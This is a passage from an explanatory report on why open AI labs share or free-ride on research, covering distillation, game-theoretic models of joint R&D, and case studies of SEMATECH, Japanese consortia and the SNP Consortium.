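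Lambert answers that closed labs have less to learn from open ones because they are some months ahead. That seems plausible for methods that open labs rediscover, but less convincing for new ones. If Muon does halve the cost of training, it saves $5 million on a $10 million run and $500 million on a $1 billion run, so the richest labs could gain the most in dollars. Large companies follow this work closely. Within about two months of Moonshot's study, Microsoft researchers published *Dion* (2025), which finds that Moonshot's code would repeat a lot of calculations with a model of 405 billion parameters. Microsoft published its analysis, but a closed lab could make the same improvement without publishing it.

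Lambert and Epoch AI mostly answer different questions. Open labs can save a lot by learning from each other even if closed labs save just as much. For a lab with little money, getting a model at half the price may matter more than how far it trails OpenAI.

### Learning from papers and training on outputs

Labs can also learn from a rival's model without knowing how it was built, by training their own model on its answers to a large number of questions. This is called distillation, although the term originally meant training on all the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers. A lab that reads a rival's paper still has to do the work it describes, while a lab that trains on a rival's outputs gets part of the result of research and training that the rival has already paid for.

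Training on another model's outputs may save more. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, produced by its reasoning model R1. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3. The gap was wider on hard science questions, where it scored 62.1 per cent against R1's 71.5, and the smallest of the new models scored 33.8. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that this method, called distillation, could let a lab come close to a leading model with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. A lab still needs its own reinforcement learning to get good results across many kinds of task.

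Epoch AI describes a case in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its model Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange came to 10,000 tokens, the total would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1.

The two kinds of learning look much the same from outside, since in both cases a lab soon matches a rival while using less computing. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. The difference could come from better methods, training on OpenAI's outputs, or a bad guess about o1. Many labs also do both. The recipe for Olmo 3 combined new methods with distillation, so we can't tell from its performance how much each contributed.

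Technical reports don't always settle the matter either. Z.ai's *GLM-4.5* describes using "a reasoning model" to produce worked solutions for training, but that passage doesn't specify whether the model was Z.ai's own, another open model or a closed one. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and the results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is wary of such tests because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on data from DeepSeek's. A model can also pick up another's habits by accident, because web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text.

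Controlled comparisons are much easier to interpret. Moonlight and its twin had the same design and training data, so a rival's outputs can't explain the difference between them. Such tests give good evidence that particular methods save computing, but how quickly a whole lab catches up is weak evidence of how much it owes to published research. Open labs can also rely more on published methods than on rivals' outputs, because a closed company could cut off the outputs by keeping its best model to itself or offering it only to selected customers.

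## Why do firms free-ride, and when does joint research help?

Z.ai used Moonshot's improvements to Muon without paying for the experiments behind them. A lab that expects to get research this way has little reason to help fund it, even if every lab would be better off when they all pay. Economists study this problem with simple games. They write down what each firm would gain or lose from each choice, then look for an equilibrium, an outcome in which no firm could do better by changing only its own choice.

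### Ten developers and one shared model

Suppose ten developers could each make $30 million from a shared open model that costs $100 million to build. None of them will build it alone, because doing so would lose $70 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $10 million and comes out $20 million ahead.

A firm does even better by letting the other nine pay. They can still fund the research at about $11.1 million each, and the firm that stayed out gains the full $30 million. Every firm has the same incentive to stay out, so the group of ten won't hold together.

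The project may still survive. If only five firms are left, they pay $20 million each, and one can safely leave because the other four would still gain $5 million each by paying $25 million. But if one of those four left, the remaining three would have to pay $33.3 million each for a model worth $30 million to them, so they would give up. Each of the four therefore keeps paying, because leaving would turn its $5 million gain into nothing. The other six have no reason to join, since a fifth payer would gain $10 million instead of the $30 million it gets by staying out. All six are free-riding, because each would have paid $25 million if the model had depended on it.

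There is also an equilibrium in which nobody pays, because a single firm can't rescue the project by offering $25 million.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed games in which each player either makes a fixed payment or doesn't, and the project goes ahead only if enough of them pay. They found that having exactly the required number of payers is an equilibrium, whether or not players get their money back when the project fails. But this doesn't determine which players pay. If four out of ten firms must pay, there are 210 possible groups of payers, and each firm would prefer one of the 126 that leave it out.

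If the firms can't agree on who pays, they may all wait for someone else. Suppose each of ten firms decides separately whether to pledge $25 million, and gets the money back if fewer than four pledge. In the only equilibrium where every firm has the same positive chance of pledging, that chance is about 11 per cent. The project then gets the four pledges it needs less than 2 per cent of the time.

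Developers rarely know in advance what a model will cost. McBride (2003) extended Palfrey and Rosenthal's game to cases where no player knows how many payers the project needs. The theory predicts that a little uncertainty increases participation when each player has a lot to gain and reduces it when the gain is small.

For example, suppose the ten developers' model could need three, four or five payments of $25 million, with equal probability, and there are no refunds. The fourth payment has only a one-in-three chance of deciding whether the model gets built, so it brings the firm that pays it an average of $10 million, less than the $25 million it pays. That firm would drop out, and the project would collapse. If the model were worth $90 million to each firm, the fourth payment would bring in $30 million on average, and a fifth firm would pay too, in case the project needed it.

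### When one firm pays for everyone

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group can fail to act even though all its members want the result, because each member gets only a small part of the benefit from its own contribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the job will fail without him, but a thousand would find it almost impossible because each would try to leave the work to the rest.

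Olson also noted that a group can avoid the problem if one member has enough to gain. If one of the ten developers is a chip maker that expects to make $150 million from the model through extra chip sales, it will pay the whole $100 million and still be $50 million ahead. The other nine then have no reason to pay anything. Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small. Wikisum's *Olson*, a set of student notes on the book, lists "privileged" groups as one of his three kinds.

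The other nine developers benefit from this arrangement, but they depend on the chip maker's sales forecast. If the chip maker came to expect only $90 million from the model, it would need partners, and by then the others would be used to getting models for free. It couldn't easily punish them either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who fund a shared good can't stop providing it to free-riders without also hurting themselves.

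Ten well-run companies may fail to negotiate a better deal because each must first decide whether to join the negotiations. Dixit and Olson (1997) raise this problem in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient result. In Dixit and Olson's model, only the companies that join bargain over the project, and the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Even a very small cost of taking part can destroy the efficient equilibrium.

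A somewhat larger cost has the same effect on the ten developers. If joining the talks costs each firm $6 million in legal fees and staff time, a group of four is no longer worthwhile, because each member would gain $5 million from the model and lose $1 million overall. A group of five fails too, because any member could skip the talks and expect the other four to build the model anyway. Those four would already have spent their $6 million each, and building the model would still gain each of them $5 million. No firm joins the talks, although the ten together could have gained $140 million even after paying for them.

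People may cooperate more than this theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports a laboratory experiment in which players of Dixit and Olson's game fell short of the best outcome, but by less than expected, particularly in larger groups. Letting them talk beforehand helped little. Companies can also sign contracts that change the payoffs, which the players could not do.

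### Joint research between rivals

In the game with ten developers, a firm makes $30 million from the model no matter who else has it. Real developers often sell to the same customers, so research that helps one can hurt another. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) modeled two such firms in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, and later work on joint research has often built on their model.

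The firms sell the same product in quantities q₁ and q₂, at a price of a − b(q₁ + q₂), which falls as they sell more. Each unit costs A to make before any research. Research of amount x₁ by firm 1 lowers its own unit cost by x₁ and firm 2's by βx₁, where β is the spillover, a number between 0 and 1. Firm i's unit cost is therefore A − xᵢ − βxⱼ, where j is the other firm. Research of amount x costs γx²/2, so doubling x quadruples the cost. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell.

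We can solve the model backwards. Once the research is done, each firm picks the quantity that earns it the most, given what the other sells. Solving for both quantities together gives

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

The last term is the effect of the rival's research. That research lowers firm i's cost by β, which lets firm i sell more, but it also makes the rival a stronger competitor. The term is positive only if β is greater than 1/2. Below that, firm i loses more from the stronger competition than it gains from the spillover.

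At these quantities, a firm's profit is bqᵢ² − γxᵢ²/2. A firm acting for itself adds research until the last bit brings in only as much as it costs, which happens when (2/3)(2 − β)qᵢ = γxᵢ. Because the firms are identical, they choose the same x, so q = [(a − A) + (1 + β)x] / 3b. Putting this into the condition gives the amount of research per firm when they act separately:

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

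If the firms coordinate their research to maximise their combined profit but still compete for customers, they also count the effect on each other. The two effects are 2 − β and 2β − 1, which add up to 1 + β. With 1 + β in place of 2 − β, the condition gives

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Coordination therefore raises research only if 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, which means β must be above 1/2. The table gives the results for a = 20, A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. Profit is per firm, after research costs.

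| Spillover β | Research, separate | Research, coordinated | Price, separate | Price, coordinated | Profit, separate | Profit, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 11.23 | 12.06 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 11.23 | 9.58 | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 11.43 | 8.00 | 16.3 | 20.0 |

When β is 0.8, a firm's research also gives its rival most of the benefit. A firm acting separately ignores its rival's gain and does too little research. When the firms count both gains, research rises from 1.75 to 3.13, and customers pay less.

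With β at 0.2, a firm keeps most of the benefit of its research and uses it to take customers from its rival. Firms acting separately spend a lot on research, partly to get ahead of each other. When they coordinate, they cut some of this spending, and research falls from 2.63 to 1.59. Their profits rise, but customers pay more.

These firms were not doing too much research before they coordinated. At this spillover, the best result for firms and customers together would take 4.69 units of research per firm, because research also benefits customers and the firms don't count that benefit.

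If two firms coordinated prices as well as research, at β = 0.8 they would do even more research, 3.78 each, but they would restrict sales and charge 11.60, more than if they had never cooperated. At β = 0.2, they would do 1.83, less than separate firms do. The 1988 article got the ranking for small spillovers wrong because of a reversed inequality, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected in an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. In the corrected version, separate firms come closest to the ideal amount of research when β is 0.4 or less.

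According to the erratum, β is usually higher for basic research than for work on a particular product, and higher when rivals' products are similar, because they can use each other's results more easily. It also depends on the firms' agreement, and can reach 1 if they run a single laboratory. For open AI, this suggests that a published training method such as Muon has a high β and settings tuned to one lab's cluster have a low one. Joint research on methods should therefore increase total research, while joint research on what each lab keeps to itself could reduce it.

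Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, reach a similar conclusion from a more general model, in which firms race to make an invention. They also consider partners that sell complements. A chip maker and an AI lab, for example, each gain when the other's product improves, so they have a reason to do more research if they take each other's gains into account, even if neither learns from the other. Partners have more reason to cut back on research when they compete more closely.

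### Sharing results without sharing costs

So far, β has stayed the same whether or not the firms cooperate, but a joint venture can also make them share more. In 1992, Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang compared firms that only share results, firms that only coordinate their spending and firms that do both. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) summarises the result: an industry that does both has lower prices and higher profits than one that does only one or neither.

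The two-firm example gives the same ranking. Suppose the firms start at β = 0.2, then agree to share all their results, which raises β to 1, but still set their research budgets separately. Research falls from 2.63 to 1.43 per firm, because each firm's research now cuts its rival's costs as much as its own. Even with full sharing, unit costs fall by only 2.86 instead of 3.16, so the price rises slightly. Profits still rise from 12.3 to 16.3 because the firms spend less on research. If they also coordinate their budgets, research rises to 4 per firm, the price falls to 8 and profits reach 20.

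Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, found the same problem with royalty-free cross-licensing, in which firms let each other use their inventions for free. Such licensing makes research more efficient but reduces innovation, however many firms take part. Informal pooling among open AI labs works much like a royalty-free licence. Labs that publish everything share their results but not their costs, so each may do less research than it would in secret.

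Sharing costs can fix this. The study notes *Katz (1986)* (2016) explain that, in Katz's model, members can agree to pay part of each other's research bills. If five labs share all their results and split all research costs equally, an extra dollar of research costs the lab that does it only 20 cents. That exactly offsets the benefits it gives away, so the members do the amount of research that maximises their joint profit. In the two-firm example, splitting the bills equally would raise research from 1.43 to 4 without either firm having to tell the other what to do.

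However, even a well-designed agreement is worth little to firms if competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. For example, two hosting companies might serve the same open model at a cost of $1 per million tokens and compete so hard that they charge exactly that. If a joint research project cuts both companies' costs to 60 cents, they will undercut each other until the price is also 60 cents. Customers save 40 cents but the companies gain nothing, so neither would pay for the project. If only one company had the method, it could charge 99 cents and make a profit of 39 cents per million tokens.

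If the partners sold to different customers, for instance legal software to law firms and design tools to chemists, both could keep much of the saving. Katz therefore expects industry-wide agreements to do the most good when members compete little, research would spill over anyway, members can share results thoroughly and the work is basic. Branstetter and Sakakibara, who tested these ideas on Japanese consortia in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, add that spending can be a misleading measure of success. If two firms cut their research from $10 million to $6 million each but share results that don't overlap, each benefits from $12 million of research.

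Firms could instead do their research separately and sell the results afterwards. Katz and Ordover see several obstacles to this. A buyer can't judge a secret method without seeing it, and may not need to pay once it has. The seller can also use its bargaining power to set a high price. If a method costs $20 million to develop and would save each of two firms $30 million, the firm that has it could charge the other almost $30 million for a licence. The other would rather develop the method itself for $20 million, so the firms spend $40 million on something they could have had for $20 million. An agreement made before the research starts avoids this. For labs that publish their work, it is also the only chance to collect money from other users, since nobody will pay for a licence to a published paper.

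### Why free-riders still need researchers

All these models assume that a firm can use another's research without any work of its own. Cohen and Levinthal questioned this in *Innovation and Learning* (1989), arguing that firms do research partly to be able to learn from others. They showed that spillovers can therefore lead an industry to do more research instead of less. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they used the title term for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows, much of which comes from its own research.

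In their model, a firm's knowledge is its own research plus the share of other people's research that it can absorb, and that share grows as the firm does more research of its own. Suppose other labs publish 100 units of research. A lab that does none of its own absorbs nothing. A lab that does 10 units can absorb half, for a total of 60 units of knowledge, and one that does 40 can absorb 80 per cent, for a total of 120. The first 10 units of research therefore add 60 units of knowledge, compared with only 10 if nobody else published.

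Spillovers still discourage research by helping rivals, as in the earlier models. Whether this effect outweighs the incentive to do research in order to learn from others depends on how hard the knowledge is to learn and how much a rival's progress hurts the firm. When learning is difficult, a firm needs more research of its own to keep up, and its rivals find it harder to use what it discovers. Cohen and Levinthal expect learning to be harder in fields that move fast or build heavily on earlier findings, and both are true of AI.

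They tested the theory with data from the mid-1970s on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers and a survey of research managers. They reasoned that firms would find basic science harder to use than applied science, because scientists don't design it around a company's needs. As they predicted, firms spent a larger share of their sales revenue on research where basic science mattered more to their industry, and a slightly smaller share where applied science mattered more. Computer science was an exception among the applied fields, possibly because it was advancing so quickly.

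In chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending was also higher where companies found it harder to protect their discoveries, although one statistical method gave a weaker result. Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of how hard anything was to learn, and their evidence comes from manufacturing long before modern AI.

Z.ai's experience with latent attention fits the theory well. Both latent attention and Muon were public, but Z.ai had to find out for itself that they worked badly together and how to fix the problem. A lab without researchers who understood both methods might have seen only a disappointing model. It may also find it hard to catch up later. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a firm that stops investing in a field can lose the ability to judge new developments in it and may not notice what it is missing.

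The need for absorptive capacity makes it much harder to free-ride on methods than on finished models. A company that downloads open weights needs engineers to run them, but it doesn't need to know why the training worked. Cohen and Levinthal similarly expect machinery to spread faster than ideas because its users need less expertise. Shared software also reduces the expertise needed. Once PyTorch included Muon, a lab could use it without understanding how Moonshot had got it to work on large models.

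A lab needs its own researchers to learn from others' work, but this gives it no reason to contribute to a joint project. It could spend heavily on learning from others and publish nothing. Consortium members have to pay for their own research staff on top of the membership fee. Cohen and Levinthal think this helps explain why joint ventures tend to work on mature technologies or shift towards short-term goals, where members can use the results more easily. A consortium that wants to do ambitious AI research would have to recruit firms with strong research teams, which are the firms best able to manage without it.

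### Where the models fit open AI badly

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model has only two firms, and both join the agreement. An open AI consortium publishes its results, so outsiders benefit too. Katz and Ordover point out that when firms cooperate because research spills over, they provide a public good for their whole industry, and other firms may prefer to stay out and get it for free.

If the example has five firms instead of two, with β still at 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, each firm earns 4.05 when they all act separately and 5.45 when all five coordinate their research. But if one firm stays out while the other four coordinate, it earns 5.92 and they earn 4.75 each. One firm will therefore stay out, and one of the other four then does better by leaving too.

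| Firms that coordinate | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.05 |
| 3 | 4.34 | 4.83 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 5.92 |
| 5 | 5.45 | – |

The group stops shrinking at three. A member that left would earn 4.28 instead of 4.34, so all three stay, but a difference of 0.06 gives them little reason to stay. The two outsiders earn more than the members do. As with the ten developers, some cooperation survives, but much less than would be best for everyone.

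Katz's model allows for firms outside the project, but it lets members learn more from each other than outsiders learn from them. If outsiders learn nothing, the last firm still outside may want to join because it would otherwise face better-equipped rivals. A fully open project gives up that incentive. Members might still get results earlier or learn things that no report contains, but the project has less to offer them in return for their money as it publishes more.

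The firms in these models are also identical, while open AI developers range from university groups to Nvidia. A method that saves 10 cents per million tokens would save $100,000 a year for a company that serves a trillion tokens a year and $100 million for one that serves a thousand times as many. Splitting the cost equally would drive away the smaller company, and splitting it by use could lead the larger one to consider doing the research alone. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) extends the two-firm model to firms of different sizes, but two firms still can't represent such a varied group.

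Differences between partners can also make cooperation easier. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, criticises the usual models for assuming that partners come from one industry, know the same things and want to split the cost of a single project. Partners from different industries have more to teach each other and less reason to fear competition. In Sakakibara's own model, which builds on Cohen and Levinthal's, such partners share more and spend more on research to learn from each other. A chip designer, a cloud company and a hospital group might therefore cooperate more easily than five labs that all sell access to a general-purpose assistant.

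Another weakness of these models is that firms do research only once, whereas AI labs keep building on each other's work. Moonshot gave away its improvements to Muon, Z.ai adapted Muon to latent attention and published how, and DeepSeek now does something similar. A lab that publishes may therefore get back an improved version of its own method, a benefit these models omit. In the two-firm example, full sharing without shared costs reduced research by almost half. The real reduction should be smaller if labs expect others to improve on what they publish, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

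This also makes it risky to prevent free-riding by excluding outsiders. Katz and Ordover cite work by Jerry Green and Suzanne Scotchmer, who found that broader patents can encourage the first invention but discourage others from building on it. A consortium that shared its methods only with its members would have more to offer them, but would also lose any improvements that outsiders might have made.

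## What did research consortia in chips and medicine achieve?

Economists have studied research consortia in several industries, and the results are mostly encouraging but hard to measure. The American chip consortium SEMATECH probably saved its members some money. Consortia in Japan helped their members produce slightly more inventions. The SNP Consortium, which drug companies set up to map human genetic variation, produced far more than it had promised.

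### SEMATECH and its rules

In the early 1980s, Japanese companies rapidly increased their share of the world chip market. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. The Defense Department worried about relying on foreign suppliers, so it agreed to match the members' payments with up to $100 million a year. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that the government's money covered just under half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million.

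SEMATECH bought manufacturing equipment, experimented with it in Austin, Texas, and passed on what it learned. It didn't design or sell chips. It aimed to make circuits finer so that companies could fit more of them on a chip. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, gives targets of 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) for 1989, 0.5 for 1991 and 0.35 for 1993. Members could also spend as much as they liked on their own research.

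Each SEMATECH member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large companies. A firm with sales of $50 million paid 2 per cent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid only half a per cent. Smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Members lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for between six and 30 months each. In a government survey, several executives said that the technology spread most easily through such personal contact.

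SEMATECH at first tried to stop outsiders from benefiting. Equipment makers could not sell machines developed with its help to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive rights to its other findings for two years. Non-members and equipment makers strongly objected to the sales ban. It hurt the American suppliers that SEMATECH was trying to strengthen, because they needed to recover their costs from as many customers as possible. SEMATECH suspended the ban in late 1991 and later ended the exclusive rights. Members kept the right to order new equipment first, which could still put them six to nine months ahead.

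By then SEMATECH had shifted its spending toward projects with equipment makers, which took about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Some members had joined for help with making more advanced chips and didn't want to pay for grants to other companies. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained about the change of direction. Intel, by contrast, believed that better production methods had saved it $200 million to $300 million, in return for about $17 million a year.

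American chipmakers also stopped losing market share, but SEMATECH may not deserve much of the credit. Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and microprocessors were becoming more important than memory chips. A 1992 summary of a report by Congress's auditors, *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program*, predicted that the consortium's work would bring American industry level with Japan but not ahead of it.

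### Did members spend less on research?

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH changed how much its members spent on research. They considered two reasons for having a consortium. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, firms do too little of the research that would also help their rivals, and SEMATECH binds them to do more. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, firms have been repeating each other's work, and SEMATECH lets them do it once and spend less. If so, a fall in spending would be a sign of success, because members would be learning as much for less money. Irwin and Klenow argue that only the commitment hypothesis justifies a public subsidy, because firms already have a good reason to save money by sharing.

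Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American chip companies between 1970 and 1993. Their 71 firms included only six of SEMATECH's 14 members, because they left out companies such as IBM whose main business wasn't chips. They measured each firm's research spending as a share of its sales, and adjusted for the firm's age, its usual level of spending, its spending the year before and changes across the industry.

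SEMATECH members' research and development spending rose from an average of 10.5 per cent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 per cent afterwards, while other firms' spending rose from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. After adjustments, Irwin and Klenow estimated that members were spending 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales less than they would have without SEMATECH. They took 1.4 per cent as a typical figure and applied it to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, which gives a reduction of about $300 million a year. This assumes that SEMATECH had no effect on sales or on other firms' research.

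Their model also gives a rough estimate of how much duplicate research SEMATECH eliminated. If 14 equal members each pay 1 per cent of sales and the government matches it, the joint budget equals 28 per cent of one member's sales. If a member's total research spending, including dues, falls by 1.4 per cent of sales, it must have cut its own research by 2.4 per cent of sales. Each dollar of joint research therefore replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14. If every member had planned to do exactly the same work, each dollar would have replaced $14.

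On these figures, members did well mainly because the government paid half. They paid 50 cents for every $1.20 they saved, and without the subsidy they would have paid a dollar. The calculation's accuracy depends on the 1.4 per cent estimate, and it assumes that joint research replaced work members would have done themselves.

Later work cast doubt on the estimate. For *SEMATECH Revisited*, a reassessment published by the National Academies, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but couldn't reproduce many of the results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of figures, one measuring research against sales and the other against assets. A cut they had published as 1.04 percentage points came out at about 0.01 in the reassessment, though a version that gave larger firms more weight still showed a cut of 1.53 points.

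The comparison group was also a poor match. Twelve of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making semiconductors, and another ten designed chips but didn't manufacture them. When Flamm and Wang kept only the dozen or so firms that made a broad range of chips, as all six members did, the estimates became too uncertain to show that SEMATECH had any effect. They then added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the results still varied a lot with the method and the choice of firms. They concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' spending "somewhat".

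Flamm and Wang also argue that a cut in research spending would not reveal why firms had joined. Sharing costs can increase research if it makes more projects worthwhile. Suppose two firms each need $60 million of preliminary research and $30 million of their own development to launch a product that will earn $80 million. Neither will go ahead alone, because it would lose $10 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million and makes a profit of $20 million. Sharing alone has raised their total research spending from nothing to $120 million. Commitment can also reduce spending when spillovers are small, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model.

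Better evidence came when the public money ended. In 1992, Tech Monitor reported that 10 of the 12 remaining industrial members had refused to pay more to make up for planned government cuts. But after the subsidy stopped in 1996, members contributed more than before. SEMATECH also began to work with foreign chipmakers, which it had previously excluded, and they later made up five of its 13 members. Flamm and Wang think the only certain conclusion is that many members found SEMATECH worth paying for. That doesn't show whether they would have started it without a subsidy.

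Outsiders probably gained too. Flamm and Wang cite a study by John Horrigan of how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Prices rose for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, but hardly moved for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. There was also some evidence of gains at companies that had never joined.

### Japan's research consortia

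Finding out which features make joint research work requires comparing many consortia. Japan had many to compare because its government had sponsored them for decades. Branstetter and Sakakibara collected data on nearly all the government-sponsored consortia between companies that started from 1980 to 1992, and had enough information to study about 145. The government usually paid part of the cost and encouraged members to share all their results.

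Branstetter and Sakakibara measured a consortium's success by how many patents each member applied for before, during and after the project. They counted the kinds of patent that officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified as closest to the consortium's goals. Strong research companies are more likely to join consortia, and governments may choose fields that are already growing quickly, so the researchers compared members with similar companies that hadn't joined, and adjusted for their earlier patents and for spending on the project.

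Patents rose at both member and non-member companies after a consortium began, but they rose more at members. The difference looked large in the simpler tests but was only about 5 per cent in the strictest one, which also accounted for lasting differences between companies and between projects. That figure counts US patents. Japanese companies had to translate and rewrite their applications to file in the United States and tended to do so only for promising ideas, so US patents are a better guide to useful inventions.

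Some consortia did much better than others. Branstetter and Sakakibara scored the similarity of members' research from 0 to 1, based on the fields in which they held patents. Many companies had joined several consortia, so they could compare the same company's results with different partners. A company obtained roughly a quarter more American patents in the consortium's field when its partners' research was 0.2 closer to its own, about the usual difference between consortia. Consortia whose managers described the research as basic also did better, as the theory predicts.

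The evidence on competition between members is weaker. The researchers used data on 591 members to check how often they sold products in the same markets. Consortia of close competitors generally produced fewer patents, but in the strictest comparison the difference could easily have been due to chance. It disappeared in a smaller group of consortia for which managers had answered a survey.

That survey doesn't support Sakakibara's theory that partners from different industries should cooperate better. A wider mix of industries didn't clearly help, and in one test it was associated with worse results. The best partners may be companies that do similar research but sell different things.

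Spending more on a consortium made little measurable difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its budget. However, they usually didn't know how much each company had spent each year, so they divided the total equally, which could have hidden a real effect.

There are also signs that members delayed patenting. Before 1990, patents on joint discoveries often belonged to the consortium rather than to the company that made the discovery. In one of the simpler tests, members' lead over outsiders in patenting fell from about 74 per cent in the fifth year after a consortium began to 14 per cent in the eighth, then jumped to 86 per cent in the ninth. Half of the consortia ended between their fourth and eighth years. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies waited until they could own the patents, although members may also have needed time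 to develop the ideas in their own laboratories.

According to interviews with the companies, members also often ran a private project alongside a joint one that looked commercially valuable. A company can therefore pay its full share of a consortium's budget and still keep its best work for itself.

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) found in *Japanese Research Consortia* that companies that often joined consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. SEMATECH's members seem to have spent less on research. Either result could be beneficial.

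### A public map of human genetic variation

The SNP Consortium is easier to judge because it set out to produce something countable. Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical "letters", and 99.9 per cent of them are the same in everyone. A single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a place where one letter differs between people. Drug companies wanted a map of SNPs to look for those associated with a disease or a bad reaction to a drug.

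Drug companies were afraid that someone else would own single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs). *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) reports that in July 1997, Abbott Laboratories announced it would invest up to $45 million in the French company Genset to build private SNP databases and patent the most useful SNPs. One gene can contain many SNPs. *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* (Merges, 2004) explains that if they had different owners, a company studying that gene might need a licence from each owner.

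Ten large drug companies, including Pfizer, Novartis and Glaxo Wellcome, launched the SNP Consortium in April 1999 with the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. The SNP Consortium (1999) set out a two-year budget of $44 million. Each company paid $3 million and the Wellcome Trust paid $14 million. Russo reports in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* that the charity's money helped to attract the companies.

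The consortium paid five academic centres to do the work and aimed to find 300,000 SNPs and map at least half of them. The three centres that searched for SNPs had quarterly targets, and the consortium could move work away from any that fell behind. Companies could withdraw only if the project underperformed. By the end of 2001, the consortium had released 1.4 million SNPs, according to *Openness as infrastructure*. The final total was 1.8 million, and contributions had passed $50 million.

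The companies appear to have saved a great deal. In the talk *New Paradigms in Industry*, Morgan (2003), a Wellcome Trust representative on the consortium's scientific committee, mentions Glaxo's estimate that a map of 150,000 SNPs would cost it about $250 million. As a consortium member, Glaxo paid $3 million for a much better map.

Pooling explains only part of this difference. If Glaxo could have bought the consortium's work alone for the same $44 million, sharing the bill would have saved it $41 million. The remaining gap, between $250 million and $44 million, must have other causes. One was the Human Genome Project, which was publishing the full human DNA sequence with public and charitable money. The consortium planned to use that sequence to find the positions of 114,000 SNPs by computer and to map only 36,000 in the laboratory, at about $193 each. Mapping all 150,000 in the laboratory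 at that price would have cost $29 million instead of $6.9 million.

### Why drug companies paid for a free map

The consortium released the map to everyone at the same time, so a drug company that had paid nothing could use it as soon as Pfizer could. The members were still willing to pay because they wanted to sell drugs rather than the map itself. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, quoted by Merges, compares them to potential customers of the private database companies. A free map would keep down the cost of their future research, even if it did the same for their rivals.

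Morgan says the large companies could have broken American competition law if they had shared the map only among themselves. According to Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, the companies also hoped regulators would trust a genetic test more if any scientist could check the SNPs behind it.

None of this fully explains why each company paid rather than leaving the cost to the other nine. The project could probably have survived without one company's $3 million, so the simple theory predicts that some would have stayed out. But members got a vote on how the consortium ran, and waiting was risky while Genset was applying for patents. The fee was also tiny for these companies. Russo puts the cost of doing the work alone at tens of millions of dollars, which is well below Glaxo's figure but much more than $3 million.

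Publishing the SNPs immediately would have helped the database companies, which could have combined them with their own data and perhaps obtained more patents. The consortium therefore applied for patents itself and kept new SNPs secret until it had mapped them. It then turned each application into a public registration, which gave up the right to a patent but still counted from the original filing date. The registrations were meant to defeat others' later claims. Eisenberg points out that, as a result, researchers who needed the data quickly had to wait or use a private collection.

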